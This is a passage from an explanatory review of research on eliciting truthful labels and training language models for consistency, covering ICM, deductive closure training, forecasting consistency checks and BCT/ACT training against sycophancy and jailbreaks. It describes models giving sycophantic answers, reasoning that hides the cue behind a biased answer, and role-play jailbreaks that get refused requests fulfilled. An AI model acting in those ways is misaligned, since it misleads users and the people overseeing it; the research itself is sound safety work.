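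The contradiction count also has little effect on the score at this setting. If the model gave each label in the last row a probability of 0.95, that row would score −18.3, higher than the correct row, despite its four contradictory pairs. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so they added a separate repair step to the search.

### The search

The number of possible labelings doubles with every claim, so nobody can score them all. ICM builds up a good one gradually:

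1. Developers pick a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. The algorithm selects another claim, which may already have a label. It favours unlabelled claims that share a consistency rule with labelled ones.
3. The model reads the labelled claims and gives the selected claim whichever label it finds more probable.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, the algorithm tries every consistent pair of labels for those two claims. It adopts the best pair if this raises the score.
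5. The algorithm compares U before and after these changes. It keeps any increase. It keeps a decrease of size d with probability e^(−d/T), where T, the "temperature", starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
6. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 5, developers fine-tune the model on the labels or use them as examples in its prompt.

Repairing contradictions before judging the new label matters when earlier labels are wrong. A correct new label might contradict several of them, and the algorithm would probably reject it if it couldn't change the earlier labels first.

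The temperature, T, lets the search accept some changes that look bad at first. For example, with α at 50, a new label with probability 0.9 lowers U by 5.3 unless it makes other labels easier to predict. The chance of keeping it is 59% at the first step but 1.6% at the thousandth, when T has fallen to about 1.3. With α at 20, the chance at the thousandth step would be 19%. Wen and colleagues reduce α to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

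The random start mattered little. In a test on the smaller of the two Llama models, accuracy dropped only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong, since the search can revisit them. Labelling every claim at the start worked worse, because the search often got stuck near the initial labels.

### Results against human and benchmark labels

Wen and colleagues mostly used pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to act as assistants. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on maths and Llama 3.1 70B on TruthfulQA and Alpaca. The benchmark labels in the table are the answers each dataset treats as correct.

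| Task | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with ICM | Compared with training or prompting on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer to a question that invites misconceptions true? (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 90.9% | Matched benchmark labels |
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 48% | 77.0% | Matched benchmark labels |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 50% | 68.0% | Beat crowdsourced human labels |
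| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | About 65% | About 80% | Matched benchmark labels and beat human labels |

ICM also did far better than CCS, which scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 53.0% on Alpaca.

Only the last two rows compare ICM with labels from people. On Alpaca, each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four. ICM therefore predicted a group's judgement better than training on individual judgements did. This is useful, but it doesn't take the model beyond what people can judge. The blog task comes closer to doing so, since five annotators were right only 60% of the time on test posts and the model did much better. However, the dataset already recorded the answers to this task.

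Wen and colleagues at first thought their results were "clearly too good to be true". They reran the method on files with the labels removed, and one co-author reproduced the findings with separate code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model.

However, the TruthfulQA result used the correct labels indirectly. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who tried to reproduce ICM in January 2026, point out that its consistency rule for this dataset is based on those labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if both are actually true or both are actually false, and opposite labels otherwise. For a question with six candidate answers, the rule allows 2 of the 64 possible labelings. If the model labels one answer with high confidence, the rule determines the other five labels, even if the model can't judge those answers itself.

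In one example, the question is which is the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The benchmark labels London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as wrong, so the rule requires the four answers to be all true or all false. Only one city can be the biggest, so the model should give "all false" a much higher probability. Because the rule relies on the benchmark's labels in this way, 90.9% is an unreliable measure of what ICM can do without supervision.

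### An assistant trained without human preferences

The most ambitious experiment used ICM to train a chat assistant. Companies usually have people compare pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to score highly on it. Wen and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with labels from Claude 3 Haiku. They used ICM to label 6,000 comparisons, trained a first reward model on those labels, and used that model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while one trained on Anthropic's human labels for the same data scored 72.2%.

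They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons against the human-supervised one. The judge was the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this did not directly test what people preferred. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data, won 92% of its comparisons against the human-supervised assistant.

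A later version of the paper added reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a more capable model. With 5,000 comparisons, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult parts of RewardBench, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model with human labels reached 66%. These results count against the expectation that human labels become less useful as models improve. Wen and colleagues reply that an unsupervised method can only draw on abilities the model already has, but they still expect it to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks.

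### Which part of the method matters?

ICM's labels contain mistakes, so its success might only mean that the models tolerate mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this by randomly changing benchmark labels until they were as accurate as ICM's. The models learned less from these than from ICM's labels. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same result on four other datasets. The largest gains, about eight points, were on two benchmarks built from opinion surveys. On one of these, equally accurate but less coherent labels gave no improvement over using no examples.

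This is good evidence that coherent labels help a model work out which concept to apply. The drawback for honesty is that a survey answer expresses an opinion and need not be true. If coherent labels can convey an opinion this effectively, they could presumably convey a widely shared false belief too. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei's *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* also applies ICM to moral judgements, where people disagree about which labels are correct.

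Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the most important part of their score. Without the contradiction count, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods and came to a different conclusion. They measured the performance gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and one with many correctly labelled examples, then how much of that gap each method closed. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of it, apparently because they show the model the format and subject of the task. Consistent bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims, developers remove the contradictions, and the results become the examples for another round of labelling, closed 83% to 100%. This method never calculates mutual predictability, although each round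 may increase it indirectly because the model bases its new labels on the old ones.

A researcher who mentored this follow-up work at first found the combination of consistency and mutual predictability very promising. The mentor later added a note to a comment on the forum announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, saying they had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

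Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble running ICM itself. With the official code, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had labelled 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same as theirs, and other researchers reported similar problems. With correct labels, developers could see when accuracy peaked and stop the search there, but ICM is meant for cases where they don't have such labels.

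The search also takes a lot of computation. Each step recalculates the probability of every label so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. For large datasets, Wen and colleagues use a variant that splits the examples into groups, fine-tunes the model on all but one group and relabels the remaining group.

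The original comparison with benchmark labels also used only about 2,000 training examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, models trained on correct labels gained around ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell almost to chance. They did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that a model learns something new from larger training runs, which it can't do from labels it generated itself.

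### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and defined that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because containing the word "sun" is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

The failure shows that the search finds a way of labelling that the model already recognises and that fits the instructions and the claims. It has no other information about what the developers want, so developers who want the truth will get it only if truth is the most prominent such pattern. As with CCS, an obvious risk is that the search finds common opinion instead.

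Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theory of methods like ICM in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that makes this dependence explicit. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but it uses the probability of each answer given all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

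In one example, the questions are which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 0.35, while mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 on either. But people who use mayonnaise on one always use it on the other, so mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3, compared with 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The most coherent pair of answers therefore comes from a single type of person, even though neither answer is the most likely by itself.

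Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for developers who combine coherence with N trusted labels. Let χ be the coherence of the correct answers, measured in bits and never above zero, and let G = 1.44 − 2χ. If developers choose the answers that best balance coherence against fit to the trusted labels, then with probability 1 − δ their accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

For example, if χ is −100 bits and δ is 5%, 2,000 trusted labels guarantee an accuracy of about 55%, and 400 give no guarantee. The guarantee improves when the pretrained model assigns a high joint probability to the correct answers. It doesn't cover ICM, which uses no trusted labels. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when a fully unsupervised search would do as well.

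They recommend taking these probabilities from a pretrained model because it is the best available approximation to whatever process generated the data. But that process includes people who repeat popular errors, so a better approximation will reproduce those errors more faithfully.

### When something else is more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a dataset contains a feature more prominent than truth. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested CCS, several other probes, and probes trained on correct labels for an easier task, hoping these last probes would carry over to harder tasks.

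In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, after a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This line lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually by less than two, so the loss seems to depend on how much a feature stands out to the model.

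Another test used statements by politicians and other public figures, each with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method labelled political leaning when the prompt asked for it, but nearly every method still gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness when the prompt clearly asked whether the statement was factually correct. In a similar test on online comments, however, bootstrapping was the only method that did not favour toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

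Some questions have no correct label. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to liberty. Ideally, a method would assign high confidence to its labels for the maths and low confidence to those for the politics, but the unsupervised methods assigned about the same confidence to both. Developers therefore could not use confidence to find the questions that the model had no basis for answering.

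They also varied the proportion of each kind of training example, which matters for safety because dangerous behaviour is usually rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless sequences of computer commands, no unsupervised method ranked harmless sequences above malicious ones more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on a simple labelled number-comparison task reached 87% on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% on the 8B model. Combining unsupervised methods with easy labelled data, or with one another, helped in some tests but not reliably.

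None of these tests involved fine-tuning, so they don't establish that a model trained on ICM's labels would fail in the same way. They also didn't include models that deliberately interfere with the method. But they show that good results on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence about harder cases, where Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go undetected. If developers used such a method to catch AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, they would have no correct labels for checking whether it had learned the wrong concept.

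Wen and colleagues suggest a way of using ICM that still relies on people, who would write the principles an assistant should follow, use ICM to judge which replies follow them, and then check that the model has understood the principles as intended. In the forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, someone asked whether the method addresses ELK. The mentor of the follow-up work replied that the method was at least related, and that its practical value would depend on cases where an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

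## Does penalising contradictions make a model's answers truer?

ICM counts contradictions to help choose training labels. Other methods penalise contradictions in a model's own answers, and several research groups have measured whether this makes those answers more accurate. Their results are more about truthfulness than honesty, because nobody gave these models a reason to lie.

When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, so the rate of contradictions sets a minimum for its error rate. If a model calls both a statement and its exact negation true on 30% of such pairs, at least 15% of its answers are wrong. Removing every contradiction lowers that minimum to zero, but the model can still give wrong answers, so an experiment has to measure consistency and accuracy separately.

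### From a logical rule to a loss

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If one sentence implies a second, and the second contradicts a third, then the first must also contradict the third. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" implies "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. A version of BERT, an early Google language model, scored about 90% on a standard test but broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where it applied.

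Gradient-based training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, whereas a model either obeys a logical rule or breaks it. Li and colleagues therefore replace "A implies B" with min(1, p(B)/p(A)), which equals 1 whenever B is at least as probable as A. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss

max(0, log p(A) − log p(B))

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to A, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and 0.3 to B, "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". A implies B, so these probabilities are inconsistent, and the loss is log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. The loss falls to zero if p(B) rises to 0.9 or if p(A) falls to 0.3. Both statements are false, so only lowering p(A) would make the model's answers truer.

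In this case training would mostly make the wrong change. Classifiers usually compute a probability from an underlying score. If A and B each have their own score, the loss pushes B's up seven times as hard as it pushes A's down (1 − 0.3 against 1 − 0.9), so the model's confident mistake about A would spread to B. But developers could also write the rule as "if Canberra is the capital, Sydney is not", which is logically equivalent. The loss then becomes log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95, and it pushes A's score down three times as hard as it pushes B's up. The way developers phrase a rule can therefore affect which belief training changes more.

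Li and colleagues treat a correct label as a rule whose condition is always true. Setting p(A) to 1 turns the formula into −log p(B), the ordinary loss for a labelled example. They trained BERT on labelled examples and two kinds of rule. One covered chains of three sentences, like the Berlin example. The other required that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. A model fine-tuned for just as long without the rules violated the three-sentence rules in 4.5% of test cases and the two-sentence rule in 19.3%. Training with the rules reduced these rates to 0.6% and 1.1%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 90.3% to 90.2% on one test set and from 84.0% to 84.2% on the other.

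Much of the gain in consistency came from answering "neutral" more often, which rarely breaks a consistency rule. In one run on 100,000 sentence pairs, the number of pairs in which the model saw a contradiction in at least one direction fell from 26,803 to 5,327. The share of those pairs in which the two directions disagreed fell from 60% to 24%. Li and colleagues expected more neutral answers because they had drawn the sentences at random from the same topics, but they had no labels to confirm that the new answers were right. They also warn that without any labelled examples, the penalties can push every answer to "neutral".

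### Rewarding the same answer to every phrasing

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT and similar models complete a factual sentence the same way however it is worded. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both lead to the same television network. The larger BERT model gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of phrasings, and its accuracy was 48.1%. Even on facts it got wrong in every phrasing, its answers matched in 48.1% of pairs. It attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft instead of Yahoo in three phrasings.

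Their penalty compares the probabilities a model gives the possible answers under each phrasing, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, calculated in both directions. If the model gives two networks probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under one phrasing and 0.5 each under the other, the penalty is 0.42, whichever network is the correct answer. Elazar and colleagues combined this penalty with BERT's ordinary training task, predicting missing words. They trained a smaller version of BERT on three kinds of fact and tested it on 25 others.

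| Training | Matching answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | Right in every phrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 58.2 | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Word prediction only | 60.9 | 46.9 | 30.9 |
| Word prediction and penalty | 64.0 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Penalty only | 80.8 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| No model: always the most common answer | 100.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The penalty made the model more reliable at giving correct answers it had already learned. But compared with training on word prediction alone, adding the penalty raised consistency by 3.1 points and accuracy by only half a point. Training on the penalty alone made the model far more consistent, but its answers were less accurate than always giving the most common answer. When Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the improved model for reading comprehension, it did no better than ordinary BERT, even on paraphrased questions.

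### Training on the consequences of a claim

Agreement between paraphrases can't reveal a conflict between two different facts. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, proposed a method that looks for these conflicts:

1. Developers take a "seed" claim from a trusted source or ask the model to write one.
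2. The model writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
3. The model gives each statement, including the seed, a probability of being true.
4. An algorithm finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false without breaking the implications and contradictions.
5. Developers fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking tasks, they can also train it to reject the ones labelled false.

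Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the seed "MSG is harmful in normal amounts", 0.3 to an implication, "Normal amounts of MSG make people ill", and 0.7 to a contradicting statement, "MSG is safe in normal amounts". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradicting statement false, so the score is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. If the seed is false, the best score is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196. The algorithm therefore rejects the seed, even though the model assigned it a probability of 0.6.

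This works because the model doubted what followed from the myth. If it had given the three statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, labelling the myth true would have scored 0.576 and labelling it false 0.064, and developers would have trained the model to believe the myth more firmly. The formula also labels a true seed false whenever the model gives it a probability below 0.5, because labelling the seed false lets every other statement take its more probable label.

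Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with the small model Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of common-sense claims. They raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5% using seeds the model wrote itself. Leaving out the consistency step gave 77.5%, so choosing a consistent set helped. But training only on seeds the model already considered probable, with no implications or contradictions, gave 80.0%, which was most of the improvement and not significantly worse than the best result.

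The coherence test used 250 pairs of similar claims, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". One claim in each pair was true. The "both false" column can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Training on the model's own claims | Calls both true (%) | Calls both false (%) | Both answers right (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
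| Probable seeds only | 20.4 | 28.8 | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| With contradictions | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 | 72.0 |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 73.0 |

Adding contradictions cut the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true from 20.4% to 12.0%, but accuracy stayed the same because the model called both claims false more often. Both claims could logically be false, since Zendaya might have grown up in France, but one claim in each pair was true, so calling both false was just as inaccurate as calling both true.

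Akyürek and colleagues also prove that training on the model's own claims can improve accuracy under certain conditions. In a simplified version, the model must answer its seed questions correctly often enough, and seeing a correct related answer must help it enough with the next question. If it gets seed questions right at least 80% of the time, a correct related answer must raise its chance of answering the next question correctly by a factor of 1.25, for example from 60% to 75%. The proof leaves out the consistency check, so it doesn't establish that the check improves accuracy.

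The same method can spread falsehoods. To test whether the model could absorb new information, Akyürek and colleagues also used the method to teach it ten false claims. The model's answers followed from those claims on 0.7% of test questions after ordinary fine-tuning, and on 41.7% after the best version of Deductive Closure Training. The researchers warn that someone could use the technique to make a model produce logically consistent misinformation.

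In their 2026 position paper, Pres and colleagues cite this method as a way to train for factual consistency. But BERT and Llama-2-7B are far weaker than current models, so these results are a poor guide to how large the effects would be today.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Consistency checks are most useful when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for systems such as superhuman chess programs and models that forecast events. We can't yet score a forecast for 2028, but we can check whether it conflicts with another forecast from the same model.

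Betting gives a natural measure of such a conflict. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't, and is willing to bet at those odds. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so the bettor pays $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities had summed to less than 100%, the bettor could have profited by buying both tickets instead.

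Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee as their measure of inconsistency. They imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, which makes the profit smaller than in the simple example. If the forecaster gives p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

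This is about 0.01 for 60% and 50%, the level at which they count a check as failed. It is about 0.06 for 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, because this market penalises errors more heavily near 0% or 100%.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters based on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and their outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. This let the researchers compare inconsistency with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The table shows how strongly each measure of inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across forecasters.

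| Measure | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. But the combined score was only a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than the models' errors on a general test, and Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Another measure of inconsistency, which compares it with the random variation expected from a finite number of samples, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, including one that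 used a small Llama model, because they feared that such weak forecasters would make the correlation look too strong.

The checks differ in how easily a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason the conditional check was the most informative of the three. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would find it difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world. The Alignment Research Center has a similar hope for its own penalty.

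Studies of factual questions disagree about how closely consistency and accuracy go together. Elazar and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 to 0.82 within the models they tested. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) reports that consistency and accuracy both rose as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was trained on more text. But *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found no apparent correlation on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. In one model family, larger models were generally more consistent across paraphrases but less truthful. One would expect this if larger models had learned popular myths more thoroughly.

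### Forcing forecasts to agree

A correlation doesn't show that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaces its forecasts with the consistent set that a bettor would use against it. For the forecaster that gave 60% and 50%, this set is about 55% and 45%. Repeating the process up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

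The gain in accuracy would probably be small because averaging similar forecasts reduces error only slightly. The forecaster's two answers imply a 60% and a 50% chance of the event. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.25, with an average of 0.205, while a forecast of 55% has an error of 0.2025. The improvement is 0.0025 whether or not the event happens. In general, averaging two forecasts that differ by d gives a Brier score (squared error) d²/4 lower than the average of their two scores. The averaged forecast can still score worse than the better of the two, so averaging could make the original forecast worse if the model answers the original question better than its negation.

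The program also can't guarantee consistency across longer chains of questions. If three paraphrases get 50%, 60% and 70%, averaging each with the next moves the first two to 55% and 65%, which still disagree. These experiments changed the model's forecasts after it made them and did not train it. Paleka and colleagues suggest training on their measures as future work and say it might or might not improve forecasting.

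### Stability as a sign of credibility

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) test whether a model's answer stays the same when the context changes. They put a relevant but uninformative sentence before a question, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sample 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added sentences. Their score, C3, is high when the two sets of answers have similar distributions, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

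Across 16 models and six benchmarks, answers with high C3 scores were more likely to be right. On short factual questions, a correct answer had a higher C3 score than an incorrect one 82% of the time, compared with 79% for agreement among repeated samples and 77% for agreement across paraphrases. C3's figure was higher than both alternatives' on all six benchmarks. It was 92% on school arithmetic but only 60% on high-school statistics, compared with 50% for guessing. Within the Llama and Mistral families, C3 scores were generally more informative for larger models, so checks of this kind may work better on current models than the BERT results suggest.

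A stable answer can still be very likely to be wrong. The models got most of the short factual questions wrong. When Wu and colleagues used C3 to pick out correct answers, well under half of the selected answers were correct, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs (average precision 0.39). They also found questions that models answered consistently but poorly, with a noticeable cluster in high-school statistics. They attribute these to misconceptions that the models share, possibly from training.

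Wu and colleagues measured stability but did not train models to increase it. Training for stability could weaken its link to accuracy, since a model might learn to repeat its first answer regardless of how well it had learned the subject. Paleka and colleagues raise the same concern about their forecasting checks. They suggest training a second model to generate the checks the forecaster is most likely to fail, so that the forecaster can't learn to pass only a fixed set.

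## Does training a model to ignore irrelevant cues make it more honest?

Wu and colleagues added uninformative sentences to questions to test how stable a model's answers were. Other researchers train models to answer the same way with and without such additions. They hope that removing the influence of a cue, such as the user's opinion, leaves the model's own view. This aim is more modest than the Alignment Research Center's, because the training needs a version of each prompt on which the model already behaves well.

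### Copying the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the best-known method, BCT. One of their examples asks how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants:

1. Developers give the model the plain question and record its reasoning and answer. GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills usually reduce the available nutrients, and chose A.
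2. They add a cue, such as "I think the answer is B". With a cue towards B, GPT-3.5 argued instead that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients, and it chose B.
3. They fine-tune the model to respond to the prompt in step 2 with the reasoning and answer from step 1.

The loss is the ordinary one for fine-tuning, −log p(clean response | question with cue). Nobody has to know whether A is correct.

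The cue suggests an option at random, so it is sometimes right. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's answer to be unrelated to the suggestion, but if every suggestion in training were wrong, a model could learn to reject whatever the user proposed.

Their main concern was that a model's written reasoning can hide why it chose an answer. They read 1,040 responses that followed a cue, and for most kinds of cue they found none that mentioned it. A reader of the oil-spill argument would think the model had chosen B because of the chemistry. On one difficult test, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses gave a biased but coherent argument, which makes the bias hard for a person to spot. BCT reduced that share to 15.1%.

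### What BCT did for GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 pairs in which the user suggested an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on its own answers to prompts without a suggested answer. They then tested both models on new tasks and on eight biases absent from the training.

The table gives the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often the model chooses a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. If the model chose wrong answer B 10% of the time without the cue and 33% with it, the rate would be 23 percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the rate is how often the model changes its answer.

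| Bias (rate in %) | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier worked example has the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the right answer in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt gives an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
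| The order of the options changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT cut the effect of suggested answers by 86% and the average effect of the other biases by 37%, compared with 12% for fine-tuning on clean prompts alone. The transfer to black squares is surprising because they are a pattern in worked examples, which has little in common with a user's opinion. When training used only one wording of the suggestion, the average effect of the other biases fell by 20% instead of 37%.

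BCT did little to stop arguments for a wrong answer from swaying the model, perhaps because the model copied the faulty steps. It reduced the influence of the order of the options no more than the control did. Developers can't make a version of the prompt without that cue, because the options have to appear in some order.

The training taught the model to disregard certain kinds of added text, but it didn't make the model's answers consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues gave it ten wordings of each question and measured the spread of its answers as entropy, which is 0 bits when all the answers agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two options. GPT-3.5 scored 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after it. The control also scored 1.10, and GPT-4 scored 0.76.

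Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% before training to 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% for the control. It fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, where the model should attend to the user's text.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these results matter now mainly as the basis for later work.

### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to newer models at Google DeepMind and compared it with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT trains the model to process a prompt with a cue as if the cue were absent, without training it on any response.

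The researchers first tested the idea without training. They recorded the activations of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a prompt without the cue, then copied them over its activations while it read the same prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. When they copied activations at only one layer, the figure was 65%.

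ACT trains the model to produce those activations itself. Let h(p; θ) be the activations at one layer and one word position when a model with parameters θ reads prompt p. The loss is the average, over all layers and all matching positions, of

‖h(p with cue; θ) − h(p clean; θ₀)‖²

Here θ₀ is the model before training, which stays fixed. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but if the activations at some position were just (0.2, −1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, −0.6) with the cue, the loss there would be 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

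Matching every position made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the run of words that both prompts end with. For "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?", this run covers the whole arithmetic question, but it would cover almost nothing if the cue came last.

ACT and BCT seem to change the model in different ways. During BCT, the activations on the two prompts moved further apart, even as the responses became more alike. ACT brought the activations closer together but hardly reduced BCT's loss.

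### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues trained separate copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist sycophancy and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting it as role-play. For the jailbreak training, they kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly but fulfilled when asked with a jailbreak.

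The last column shows ordinary fine-tuning on responses from older models.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Before training | ACT | BCT | Older models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy training* | | | | |
| Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Accuracy without a suggestion (MMLU) | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| *Jailbreak training* | | | | |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 11.2 |
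| Jailbreaks that succeed (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 | 13.9 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 | 82.6 |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 | 87.5 |

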